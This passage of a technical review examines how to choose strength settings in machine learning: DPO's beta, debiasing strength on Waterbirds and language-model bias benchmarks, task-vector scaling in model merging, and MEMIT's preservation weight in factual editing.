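With beta at 0.1, a common default, training halved the model's accuracy. Only the two largest betas improved on the original model, and neither matched ordinary fine-tuning. The best-scoring beta was also the largest tried, so the true optimum may be higher. It must still be finite, because a large enough beta would leave the model almost unchanged, with accuracy back at its original 10.63%. The scores at betas of 2 and 5 are too close to rank because each has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points or more.

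In *GAW-PO*, Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on about 209,000 published preference pairs and averaged its scores on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering. Standard DPO did best near β = 0.02 and much worse below that, losing almost all of its performance at 0.002.

| | Hiss and colleagues | Dutulescu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
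|---|---|---|---|
| Best beta | 5 | About 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Betas tried | 0.1 to 5 | 0.002 to 0.2 | 0.002 to 0.1 |
| Source of preferences | The small model itself | Published dataset | Trained judge |
| Training pairs | Fixed | Fixed | New ones from the current model |
| Learning rate | 0.000005 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Passes over the data | 4 | 1 | New pairs at each step |
| Score | Correct sums | 11 benchmarks | Rating by a related judge |

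The range of beta values tested on the sums barely overlaps the other two ranges. Hiss and colleagues tried only values of 0.1 and above, while Raychev and colleagues stayed at or below 0.1, and both found their best value at the edge of the grid. The results conflict at 0.1, which was far too strong for the sums and too weak for the stories, and at 0.002, where standard DPO collapsed on the benchmarks but online DPO produced the highest-rated stories.

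Noisy labels probably explain much of the conflict at a beta of 0.1. The small model's rankings of solutions had an average correlation of only 0.15 with those of a much stronger model. When labels are this noisy, reward and true value have little covariance, and moving further toward the labels mostly means learning their errors. Hiss and colleagues also suspect noise, and their results on school mathematics problems fit this explanation. DPO raised accuracy there by 7.7 points with the stronger model's preferences and by 1.5 with the small model's own. They did not test the explanation directly by sweeping beta with the better labels on the sums.

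Fresh pairs probably explain part of the conflict at a beta of 0.002. In online DPO, the judge rates the current model's answers, so if the model starts to favour a strange kind of answer, that kind soon appears in the training pairs and can be rejected. A fixed dataset doesn't provide this correction. A small beta is therefore safer online, provided that the judge recognises the strange answers as bad.

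The stories also had the lowest learning rate, a tenth of that in the benchmark study, so a given beta probably allowed less movement in the same number of steps. Stories are much longer than sums, too. In the story experiment, the recorded KL divergence at the best checkpoint was 0.061 at β = 0.1 and 0.887 at β = 0.002, about 15 times as large for a beta 50 times smaller. These figures are approximate because Raychev and colleagues' analysis smoothed them before saving, and some of the saved values are negative, which a true KL divergence can't be. Comparable measurements from all three studies would show whether the best models had moved similar distances.

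Changing how DPO penalizes rejected answers can change the best beta, even when the model, data, learning rate and score stay the same. Standard DPO penalizes every token of a rejected answer, including correct steps that the preferred answer shares. Dutulescu and colleagues' method, GAW-PO, reduces the penalty on tokens where it would interfere with learning the preferred answers. With GAW-PO, the average score kept improving as β fell to 0.002, by which point standard DPO had collapsed.

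Much of that stability came from a smaller penalty. At β = 0.002, GAW-PO averaged 47.8 over the 11 benchmarks. The average was 45.7 when every rejected token had the same weight of 0.489, the mean of GAW-PO's weights, and 44.5 when the weights were random. An engineer who changes how the loss treats rejected answers therefore has to tune beta again.

### Letting beta adapt

Since the best beta depends on the data, some methods adjust it during training. Lakara and colleagues cite one of them, β-DPO, for its finding that data quality influences the best value. It sets beta separately for each batch of pairs:

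β = β₀[1 + a(M − M₀)]

Here M is the average reward gap in the batch, as implied by the current model, and M₀ is a running average of earlier gaps. A batch with unusually large gaps gets a larger beta, which makes the update more conservative. The method also filters out pairs with extreme gaps. People still choose the starting value β₀, the sensitivity a and the share of pairs to keep. With a = 0 and no filtering, the method is ordinary DPO.

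ε-DPO, a method from 2025, works on single pairs. It estimates how strongly the model would prefer the better answer at a slightly larger and a slightly smaller beta, and adjusts beta for that pair if the preference changes consistently in one direction. Somebody still has to choose the starting beta and ε, the size of the adjustment.

Both methods rely on the model and the preference labels. They can respond to unusually easy or confusing pairs, but they cannot detect a fault that all the labels share. If the labels consistently favour flattery, the preference for flattering answers will look clear and reliable. An engineer who uses an adaptive method still needs to sweep the starting value, score the models on something other than the labels, and record the KL divergence.

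GAW-PO can also be seen as adaptive beta, with a different strength for each rejected token. It still needed a beta sweep, because its average score rose from 42.0 at β = 0.1 to 47.8 at β = 0.002. This 5.8-point gain was much larger than its 1.0-point advantage over the standard DPO baseline in the main comparison.

### Choosing beta on the benchmark in the results table

Training runs are expensive and good benchmarks are few, so researchers are tempted to choose beta on the same benchmark that they report. Hiss and colleagues selected checkpoints on a separate validation set, but the scores for β = 5 in their sweep, 13.56% for single attempts and 53.00% for at least one success in eight, are identical to the DPO scores in their main comparison. Apparently they used the same 200 questions to compare betas and to report the final result. This barely weakens their argument, because choosing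 beta this way could only favor DPO, and DPO still did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

Dutulescu and colleagues swept beta on the 11 benchmarks they report, then used GAW-PO's best value in several further experiments. A gain of 5.8 points is too large to be luck, since repeated runs usually differed by less than a point on each benchmark. The main results are harder to interpret as a comparison between methods, because GAW-PO and standard DPO both used a beta of 0.1 but GAW-PO's learning rate was five times as high. The sweep used the higher rate for both methods, which performed similarly at the larger betas. The stronger evidence for GAW-PO is therefore that its best result in the sweep beat standard DPO's best.

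*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a harder case to judge. Its methods, RDPO and ML-RDPO, use ratings as well as preferences, so the model learns how much better the preferred answer is. RDPO has a second coefficient, β₁, which sets how much to trust the ratings, and ML-RDPO has a variance setting with the same purpose. Viano and colleagues tried five values of each on one model, Zephyr-7B, and used the best ones for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B as well. They report results for all three models, and they kept DPO's β at 0.1 throughout.

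If the five values were ranked on the same benchmarks that appear in the results, the winner's curse somewhat inflates the Zephyr scores. The Llama and Mistral scores are better evidence because their settings came from another model, though any quirk of the shared benchmark questions would carry over. RDPO came first in three of the six combinations of model and benchmark and second or third in the others. The judging design is sound because GPT-4 supplied the ratings and a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared the answers.

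The larger problem is that the two methods may not have had the same strength. RDPO's ideal policy is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) exp(r/β + r̂/β₁)

where r̂ is the rating. The chosen value of β₁ was 0.1, the same as β. If the ratings match the rewards, the exponent is 20r, which is what DPO would have at β = 0.05. Some of RDPO's advantage could therefore come from pushing twice as hard toward the preferred answers. A sweep of DPO's own beta, with as many values as the new coefficients received, would separate the benefit of the ratings from the benefit of a stronger setting.

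In the same study, Viano and colleagues swapped the ratings of the preferred and rejected answers in up to 30% of the training pairs. Performance fell quickly at β₁ = 1/40, a setting that relies heavily on the ratings, but hardly changed at β₁ = 1/10. A sweep with clean ratings could not have revealed this difference, so an engineer who expects errors in future data should include some in the validation runs.

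For a fair comparison, each method should get the same number of trials, ideally with one set of benchmarks withheld until the end. If only one method can have a full sweep, it should be the baseline, because a new method that beats a tuned baseline without being tuned itself has a real advantage. If a tuned method beats DPO at its default beta of 0.1, it may have won only because its beta was better.

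## Choosing the strength of debiasing

Average accuracy is a poor score for choosing the strength of debiasing, because it gives little weight to the rare cases that debiasing should help. The standard example is Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, which a classifier must sort into waterbirds and landbirds. In the training images, 95% of birds of each type appear on the matching background, so a model can do well by looking mostly at the background. Such a model tends to misclassify waterbirds on land, such as a mallard in a bamboo forest.

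Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, report how often an ordinary classifier is right about each combination:

| Bird and background | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.3% |
| Landbird on water | 73.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.6% |

The average accuracy is 97.3% when each combination is weighted by how common it is in training. Accuracy on the model's worst group, called worst-group accuracy, is only 72.6%.

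Because 95% of the training images have matching backgrounds, one point of accuracy on those images raises the average as much as 19 points on the rest. Suppose one setting gets 99% of matching images right and 60% of the others, while a second setting gets 94% and 88%. The first has the higher average, 97.1% against 93.7%, although the second is 28 points better on the birds with mismatched backgrounds, which debiasing is meant to help.

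### What each method scales

Debiasing methods for classifiers differ in what they change, and therefore in what "strength" means.

| Method | What it does | What sets the strength |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Shows the model examples from rare groups more often | The weight on those examples |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | Trains a first model briefly, then trains a second on data that repeats the first one's mistakes | The number of repeats, and how long the first model trains |
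| Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) | Shifts weight during training toward the groups with the highest loss | How fast the weights shift |
| Data removal | Deletes training examples that hurt the worst groups | The number of deleted examples |

JTT's strength can be very high. On Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues chose by search to repeat the first model's mistakes 100 times, where one repeat is the same as ordinary training. The mistakes included about 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, which made up 19% of the total. That implies roughly 256 mistakes among 4,795 images, so repeating the mistakes 100 times raises their share of the training data from 5% to about 85%.

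The effect of reweighting depends on regularization and training time as well as on the weight, so an engineer has to tune all three together. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, point out that if a linear classifier can separate the training data perfectly, long training without regularization leads to the same result whatever the weights. They found a similar pattern in deep networks. When they allowed only weakly regularized models, worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting by group, but by only 1.5 points when they cut every group down to the size of the smallest.

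*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) removes training examples based on their estimated effect on the groups with high loss. The method can either search for the number of deletions that gives the best worst-group accuracy on validation data, or delete every example whose estimated effect is harmful. When the task was to judge age from faces, the second option deleted slightly too many examples but still raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 75.6%. It needed far fewer deletions than the 30,000 required to balance the groups.

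### Tuning for the average undoes the debiasing

Liu and colleagues tuned each of three methods twice, once for average validation accuracy and once for worst-group validation accuracy. None uses group labels in training. CVaR DRO concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, and Learning from Failure (LfF) gives more weight to examples that are hard for a deliberately biased model. In the second dataset, CelebA, the task is to predict whether a celebrity has blond hair, and blond men are the rare group. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

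| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

When tuned for the average, all three did worse than ordinary training tuned for the worst group, which reached 72.6% on Waterbirds and 47.2% on CelebA. Tuning for the average usually led to weaker regularization and longer training, both of which make it easier for the model to keep using the shortcut.

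Idrissi and colleagues found that methods trained with group labels also lose worst-group accuracy when their settings are chosen by average validation accuracy. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each of four datasets. The last column below shows the average worst-group accuracy after this choice, calculated by subtracting the drops they report.

| Method | Group labels in training | Tuned for worst group | Tuned for average |
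|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5% | 57.9% |
| JTT | No | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Reweighting by class | No | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Reweighting by group | Yes | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Cutting groups to equal size | Yes | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Ordinary training with a group-labelled validation set beat group DRO without one by about 8 points, even though group DRO had a group label for every training image. Much of the information that removes the bias therefore comes from the validation set. A method that needs no group labels in training may still get most of its benefit from group labels in the validation set.

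The larger search also changed the ranking of methods. Liu and colleagues found that JTT beat ordinary training by 14 points on Waterbirds and 34 on CelebA. Idrissi and colleagues found that JTT scored 85.6% on Waterbirds and ordinary training 85.5%, and that JTT was 4 points behind on CelebA, though its results there varied a lot between runs. Liu and colleagues had tried only three combinations of learning rate and regularization per dataset for ordinary training, so a poorly tuned baseline may explain much of JTT's original lead.

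### How noisy the right score is

Worst-group accuracy often depends on very few examples. *ExMap* (2024) lists 1,199 validation images for Waterbirds, in groups of 467, 466, 133 and 133. Jain and colleagues confirm that the worst group, waterbirds on land, has 133. If the true accuracy on that group is 85%, the standard error is

√(0.85 × 0.15/133) = 0.031

or about 3 points. For average accuracy over all 1,199 images, it is less than 1 point. Average accuracy thus has the smaller sampling error but a far larger score-goal gap.

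Liu and colleagues tested how few validation examples JTT needs:

| Validation set | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| One fifth | 84.0% | 81.1% |
| One tenth | 86.9% | 81.1% |
| One twentieth | 76.0% | 82.2% |

The caption places the drop at one twentieth on CelebA, but in the reported numbers it occurs on Waterbirds. A tenth of the Waterbirds set contains about 13 waterbirds on land, which gives a standard error of 10 points. That was apparently enough because the setting chosen for average accuracy was 24 points worse than the one chosen for the worst group. A twentieth contains about seven such birds, which raises the standard error to about 13 points. The identical CelebA figures suggest that the search kept choosing the same model.

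A small validation set can therefore rule out a disastrous strength, but it can't rank two good ones. Even the full set is too small to distinguish settings that differ by a point or two. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 1,275 images of waterbirds on land.

Taking the minimum over groups also biases the score downward. If the true accuracy is 85% for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the lower of the two measured accuracies will average about 83.6%. The understatement grows with more groups. The winner's curse biases the score upward, but the two errors don't reliably cancel. With 50 equally good models and independent errors, the winner's curse would inflate the best score on 133 images by about 7 points.

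An engineer who can label more images should choose them from the rare groups. Adding 300 images in the existing proportions adds only about 33 waterbirds on land and lowers the standard error from 3.1 to 2.8 points. Adding 300 images of waterbirds on land lowers it to 1.7 points.

### Choosing without group labels

When nobody has labelled the groups, an engineer can try to infer them from a biased model's mistakes. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) first trains a simple classifier that is likely to rely on the shortcut, then sorts the validation examples into cells by true label and by that classifier's prediction. A landbird misclassified as a waterbird probably has water behind it, so its cell stands in for the group "landbird on water". The validation score is the average accuracy over the cells, or the accuracy on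 the worst cell when there are few classes.

They used this score to tune a method called logit adjustment, which accounts for the shortcut separately during training so that the main model is less likely to learn it. The coefficient η sets the strength of the adjustment, and η = 0 is ordinary training. Without group labels, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA, where the standard deviation between runs was 3.7 points. A related method tuned with group labels reached 90.5% and 88.1%.

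The inferred groups are useful only if the biased classifier gets the rare cases wrong. If it learns the training set too well, it gets them right, and the score becomes ordinary accuracy again. To limit this, Tsirigotis and colleagues put a simple linear classifier on top of features learned without labels. In a search on a dataset of corrupted images, the resulting score had a 0.82 correlation with test accuracy averaged equally over the true groups. The correlation was 0.69 when the whole biased network was trained on labels.

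Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information*, measure what an engineer loses by tuning without group labels. Their Price of Unawareness is

(best worst-group accuracy of any setting tried) / (worst-group accuracy of the setting with the highest average validation accuracy)

Both accuracies come from test data. A price of 1 means that choosing by average accuracy lost nothing, and a price of 1.5 means that the best available setting was 50% better than the chosen one. On Waterbirds they found:

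| Method | Price | Worst-group accuracy, chosen setting | Worst-group accuracy, mean of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.03 | 44.9% | 27.2% |
| LfF | 1.32 | 51.1% | 51.7% |
| JTT | 1.36 | 44.5% | 49.6% |
| MaskTune | 1.53 | 35.7% | 46.8% |

MaskTune retrains a model after hiding the parts of each image that it relied on most. For JTT and MaskTune, choosing the setting with the best average accuracy was worse than picking one at random, which means the search favored settings that debiased less.

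A method can score about the same with and without labelled validation data and still be poor. For ordinary training, the ratio of the two scores was close to 1 because none of its settings did much for the worst group. For TAB, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' method, the ratio is exactly 1 because there are no debiasing settings to tune. TAB records each training example's loss throughout a first training run, splits each class into two clusters by loss history, and repeats examples from the smaller cluster until the two are equal in size. It reached 55.9% on Waterbirds, better than the methods in the table but well below the results with labelled validation data.

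Group information can also leak into a search that appears not to use it. The Waterbirds validation set contains equal numbers of each bird on land and water, so even plain average accuracy on it favors debiasing. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues weighted the validation images to match the training set's group proportions, and avoided settings from earlier papers, which may have been tuned with group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues list MaskTune at 86.4% on Waterbirds without group labels, 51 points above the result here. The two figures come from different networks and procedures, so leakage may explain only part of the difference.

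### Groups nobody labelled

A good worst-group score does not guarantee good accuracy on groups outside the list. Suppose 5% of the photographs of waterbirds on land were taken at dusk, and the classifier gets only 40% of those right. If it gets 87.4% of the others right, the group's accuracy is still 85%. The search could easily select a strength that improves accuracy on the daytime photographs but reduces it on the dusk ones.

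Jain and colleagues explain why no method can solve this in general. For any imperfect classifier, somebody could define a group consisting only of its mistakes, on which its accuracy would be zero. A method that works without labels must therefore assume something about which groups matter. Jain and colleagues assume that an important group relies on different training examples from the rest of the data. They look for the strongest such division in each class and treat the two sides as groups.

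Using inferred groups worked fairly well on known biases. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 81.0% with inferred groups and 87.2% with labelled validation groups, and on the blond-hair task 83.8% and 90.0%. But on MultiNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the researchers looked through the candidate divisions and picked the one that separated sentences with and without negation. They already knew that negation was the shortcut in that dataset. An engineer facing an unknown bias would have to recognise the important division without such knowledge.

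These methods are still useful for finding candidate groups. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the same approach separated pictures of tench, a freshwater fish, into those with people and those without. An engineer can decide whether such a division matters and, if it does, label some examples and add the group to the selection rule.

### Debiasing strength in language models

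The same problem arises in language models, where the groups are less clearly defined and debiasing can damage many more abilities. In a 2024 study, Anthropic researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with features related to social bias. They found a moderate range of strengths that changed the model's bias scores without much harm to its general abilities. Even within that range, some features changed biases other than the ones their names suggested.

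Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, looked for such side effects on a larger scale. They applied four debiasing methods to ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, targeting bias about gender, race, religion or profession, and measured all four biases each time. The test, StereoSet, gives a context such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible next sentences: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is unrelated. It produces three scores:

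- The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage of cases in which the model finds at least one of the two related sentences likelier than the unrelated one.
- The stereotype score (SS) is the percentage in which it finds the stereotype likelier than its opposite, so 50 is ideal.
- The combined score, ICAT, is LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS)/50.

The combined score improved significantly for the targeted bias in only 20.6% of cases and worsened significantly for the other biases in 31.5%. On average, methods aimed at profession bias lowered the combined score for professions by 3.2 points, and those aimed at racial bias lowered it by 1.7 points for race and 3.2 points for professions.

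These results cover only one debiasing strength. Two of the four methods find a direction in the activations associated with the bias and subtract α times the part of each activation that lies along it. Chand and colleagues always used α = 1, which removes that part completely, while 0.5 would remove half. A weaker setting might have avoided some of the harm, or might have had no effect. The same α was also not equally strong in both methods, because one changed a single layer and the other changed five. The single-layer method reduced the targeted stereotype score in 35% of runs, and the five-layer method did so in 42.5%.

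Some of the side effects may be noise, particularly for religion, which had both the largest helpful and the largest harmful effects. StereoSet has only 78 items on religion, so one changed answer moves a score by 1.3 points. Chand and colleagues acknowledge that small categories exaggerate the effects.

Choosing a strength by the combined score could also favor one that badly damages the model's language ability, unless the rule sets a minimum LMS. A model that ranked the three sentences at random would put the unrelated one first a third of the time, so by the definition above its LMS would be about 67. Its SS would be 50, which gives a combined score of about 67. A fluent model with an LMS of 95 and an SS of 70 would score only 57.

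Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, varied the strength of steering in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to reduce four families of bias. These were judgment biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate; information-processing biases, such as preferring a product because of the order in which the descriptions appear; social stereotypes; and response habits, such as picking the first option. For each family, they tried 31 strengths from 0 to 3 at three layers, using 100 samples, and then measured the effect on 25 benchmarks of other abilities.

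| Bias | Llama strength | Qwen strength | Average bias reduction | Qwen's change in ability (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment | 2.6 | 3.0 | 27.9% | −19.0 |
| Information processing | 3.0 | 3.0 | 28.4% | −10.8 |
| Social | 1.7 | 0.4 | 29.7% | −0.3 |
| Response | 1.6 | 0.3 | 26.0% | −1.1 |

Llama lost less than 1 point of ability on average. On Qwen, similar reductions in bias came with very different losses of ability, so the losses could not be predicted from the bias score alone. Huang and colleagues describe the chosen settings as Pareto-optimal, but a 2-point limit on lost ability would have ruled out Qwen's settings for judgment and information processing. Three of the eight chosen strengths were the largest on the list, so even stronger steering might have achieved a better bias score.

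In the control experiments, random directions reduced bias nearly as much as directions built to reduce it, which did only 1.6% better. Vectors built for one family also worked about as well on the others. As with Kelkar and colleagues' role vectors on Qwen, much of the effect may come from pushing the activations hard in any direction. If so, a search that scores only bias could be choosing how much to disrupt the model.

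Chance may also account for part of the reductions. The unsteered bias score is 0.5, so a 28% reduction is 14 points. With 100 samples, each score has a standard error of about 5 points. If all 93 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best-scoring one would look about 12 points better than it was. The real inflation is probably much smaller, because neighbouring strengths share most of their errors.

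For some of these biases, steering may be unnecessary. Huang and colleagues found that a debiasing instruction in the prompt greatly reduced response biases and somewhat reduced social ones, but made judgment biases worse. They recommend reserving steering for judgment and information-processing biases, and carefully monitoring the model's abilities. On Qwen, steering did the most damage in those two cases, so an engineer might reasonably choose a strength of zero.

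Other searches have not found a typical strength either. *SteeringSafety* (2025) chose steering coefficients by validation score for several concepts, including explicit and implicit bias, and found little consistency in the chosen values across methods. The most common choices had magnitudes of 1 and 3, the smallest and largest available.

### Whether a fairness metric is the goal

People disagree about whether a fairness metric can be the goal or only stands in for one. Many papers on group robustness treat worst-group accuracy as the goal. For example, if a hospital decides that a diagnostic model must be right at least 80% of the time for every listed group of patients, then accuracy on those groups is its goal. On this view, tuning for the metric creates no gap between the score and the goal, as long as the validation patients resemble future ones.

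The opposing view is that people want fair treatment, and every metric captures only part of it. The choice of metric can change the best strength, as in this invented example, where stronger debiasing gradually lowers accuracy for group A:

| Strength | Group A | Group B | Mean of groups | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 96% | 80% | 88% | 80% | 16 |
| Medium | 91% | 84% | 87.5% | 84% | 7 |
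| Strong | 81% | 80% | 80.5% | 80% | 1 |

Weak debiasing scores best on the mean, medium on worst-group accuracy, and strong on equal accuracy. Strong debiasing leaves group B no better off than weak debiasing does. Researchers have defended all three metrics. Tsirigotis and colleagues justify the mean on the grounds that it gives every group equal weight, while Liu and colleagues note that research on fairness often aims to equalize losses between groups.

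Accuracy also treats different mistakes as equal. One common dataset labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic and forms 16 groups by pairing each label with eight identities, such as Muslim or female. Worst-group accuracy counts deleting a harmless comment about Muslims the same as leaving up an abusive one, so it does not match the goal of someone who thinks one mistake is much worse than the other.

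Treating the metric as the goal is easiest to justify when the metric measures the actual decision for the people affected, and an accountable body has chosen it openly. Benchmarks for language models rarely meet that standard. Chand and colleagues cite critics who argue that StereoSet reflects the norms of a particular time and place, and that some of its supposed stereotypes are harmless or ambiguous. *Collective Bias Mitigation via Model Routing and Collaboration* (2026) reports lower bias on ambiguous English questions from BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, but adds that this does not establish general trustworthiness.

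On those ambiguous questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information. A model steered so strongly that it always answered this way would get a perfect score on them but be useless for questions that the text does answer. An engineer who tunes on BBQ should therefore include questions with a clear answer, and check that the model still gives the correct answer when it matches a stereotype.

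## Choosing the scale of weight edits, model merges and unlearning

A developer who edits a model's weights can often choose the strength after the expensive training is over. The simplest edit, as in basic model merging, adds λ times the difference between the fine-tuned and original weights. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this difference a task vector, τ, and write the edited weights as

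θ_new = θ + λτ

where θ is the original weights. At λ = 1 this gives the fine-tuned model. A developer who wants the model to lose an ability can subtract the vector instead. Trying another λ takes no training, only some arithmetic and another round of scoring.

### Scaling a task vector

To make image classifiers forget a task, Ilharco and colleagues tried 21 scales from 0 to 1 and chose the largest one at which the model retained at least 95% of its original accuracy on ImageNet, the control task. For language models, they subtracted a vector learned from toxic comments and chose the largest scale that left perplexity within 0.5 of the original. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* still used the 95% accuracy threshold in 2025.

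The rule sets λ from the control score alone, so it doesn't account for how much the model has forgotten. On the largest image model, accuracy fell from 68.3% to 50.8% on a scene recognition task and from 76.4% to 2.7% on handwritten digits, with ImageNet accuracy above 72% in both cases. The model kept most of its scene recognition ability. The edit went too far on digits, because a model with no information about them would still be right about 10% of the time. To score only 2.7%, the model must still be distinguishing the digits and systematically giving wrong answers. A smaller λ would probably have come closer to removing the ability.

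A score for the target can also fail to reflect damage to the model. *Look the Other Way* (2025) subtracts task vectors, scaled by λ, from models that design molecules. As λ grows, the success rate rises, levels off (typically for λ between 0.30 and 0.50), and then falls, while the share of valid molecules falls throughout. The paper suggests starting at 0.30 and raising λ until the success rate drops. On a plateau, this reduces validity without improving success, so stopping where the plateau begins makes more sense.

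When developers merge several fine-tuned models into one, they usually multiply the sum of the models' task vectors by λ and choose λ by average validation accuracy across the tasks. Ilharco and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.5 were close to the best in many cases, but they recommend tuning λ because the best value varied.

Part of this variation arises because vectors for different tasks are nearly at right angles, so the sum of N vectors of equal length is about √N times as long as one of them. To keep the total change the same size, λ has to shrink from 0.5 for two tasks to 0.25 for eight. *Model Merging in the Essential Subspace* (2026) reports that the scale chosen on validation data falls as the number of tasks grows, and suggests the same cause.

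Some methods scale the mean of the vectors instead of the sum. *Change Partners at Every Layer* does this for one of the methods it compares. With eight vectors, a λ of 2.4 on the mean is the same edit as 0.3 on the sum, so readers can't reuse a published λ without knowing whether it multiplies the mean or the sum.

Averaging over tasks can also hide a low score on one of them. Ilharco and colleagues' best merge of eight models kept 91.2% of the specialised models' accuracy on average. Seven tasks at 95% and one at 65% would give nearly the same average. A developer who needs every task to work should also check the lowest task score.

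### Merging without validation data

People who merge downloaded models often have no labelled examples for some of the tasks, but they can set the scale with a fixed formula. *CORAM* (2026) uses λ = κ√N, where κ depends on a measure of dispersion in the base model. In two of its merges, the formula scored 42.61 and 42.96, while the best of 12 searched values scored 42.77 and 42.96. The search covered only 2.1 to 3.0, so it shows that the formula works about as well as nearby values. The formula's constants came from earlier searches, and only one base model had high dispersion, so the formula is much less certain for high-dispersion models.

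Another option is a merging method whose results barely depend on the scale λ. *Model Merging* (2026) tried scales from 0 to 3 for its method, TSV-Merge, and found that tuning gained too little to justify the computation, so it uses no validation data. That finding doesn't apply to plain task arithmetic, for which Ilharco and colleagues recommend tuning.

A developer with unlabelled examples can use a substitute score. *αTransfer* (2026) describes two. AdaMerging picks the coefficients that minimize the entropy of the merged model's predictions on unlabelled test inputs, which favours confident predictions. But a model that labels every picture "cat" with complete certainty has zero entropy, and more unlabelled pictures wouldn't reveal the problem. DivMerge compares the merged model's outputs with those of each fine-tuned model, which would detect this failure but would also reward copying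 the fine-tuned models' mistakes. αTransfer itself moves the search to a smaller model, which saves computation, but the developer still has to choose a score.

Even a few dozen labelled examples per task would expose a disastrous λ, so it is usually worth labelling some before relying on any of these substitutes.

### Inserting facts

Factual editing changes what a model believes about particular subjects, for example that Michael Jordan plays baseball. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, treat a weight matrix as a memory. It receives a vector for the subject, called a key, and returns a vector carrying facts about that subject. Their method, MEMIT, can insert thousands of facts at once. In each layer it edits, the change to the matrix is

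Δ = RKᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

K contains the keys of the new facts, and R is the difference between the desired and current outputs for those keys. C is the average of kkᵀ over keys k from ordinary text and represents the existing memories. The coefficient λ, typically 15,000, is the weight on preserving those memories, so a larger λ makes the edit weaker.

For a single fact with key k, the layer stores a share s/(λ + s) of the wanted change, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k is larger for more unusual keys. If s is 15,000, the layer stores 75% of the change at λ = 5,000, half at 15,000 and 25% at 45,000. The direction of the edit doesn't depend on λ, so raising λ weakens a single-fact edit without making it more precise. If a question about Kobe Bryant receives a fifth as much of the change as one about Jordan, it does so at every λ. ROME, MEMIT's predecessor, inserts one fact exactly, which corresponds to λ = 0.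 When an editor inserts many facts together, λ also affects how they interfere with one another.

The best preservation weight λ depends on the model and the method. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) runs MEMIT with λ = 15,000 on GPT-J and λ = 4,000 on LLaMA. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), MEMIT performs best at a lower λ than EMMET, a related method.

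Meng and colleagues judge edits by the harmonic mean of three scores: how often the model gives the new answer (efficacy), how often it does so when the question is rephrased, and how often it is right about unrelated facts (specificity). After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT scored 96.7% on efficacy, 89.7% on rephrased questions and 26.6% on specificity. The specificity score is low, but close to the unedited model's 27.0%.

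The harmonic mean counts that ignorance as damage. At these scores, one point of specificity counts as much as 13 points of efficacy. If the model had known 90% of the unrelated facts, one point of specificity would count as much as about 1.2 points of efficacy. So the less the model knew before the edit, the more choosing λ by this composite favours preservation. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) found a similar problem on another dataset, where an unedited Llama 3 model scored zero on about half the items by one accuracy measure of specificity. Counting how many unrelated answers the edit leaves unchanged is better. It also detects when one wrong answer changes to another, which accuracy misses.

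### Letting the edited model finish its answer

Editing studies usually measure efficacy with teacher forcing. At each step, the evaluator gives the model the correct answer so far and checks only the next token. Suppose an answer has five tokens and the model gets each one right 90% of the time when the earlier ones are correct. The teacher-forced score is 90%, but the model would produce the whole answer by itself only 59% of the time.

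Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested six editing methods on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly. The methods included FT-M, a form of fine-tuning, and WISE, which stores new facts in added memory. When the edited model wrote its own answers and a language model judged them, the average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% under the usual evaluation. To find the cause of the gap, they changed the scoring one step at a time on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 questions.

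| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 90.8% |
| Model continues from its own tokens | 96.7% | 92.9% | 100% | 76.5% |
| Judge replaces token matching | 95.4% | 88.6% | 100% | 70.0% |
| Model also decides when to stop | 47.8% | 46.1% | 20.2% | 4.6% |

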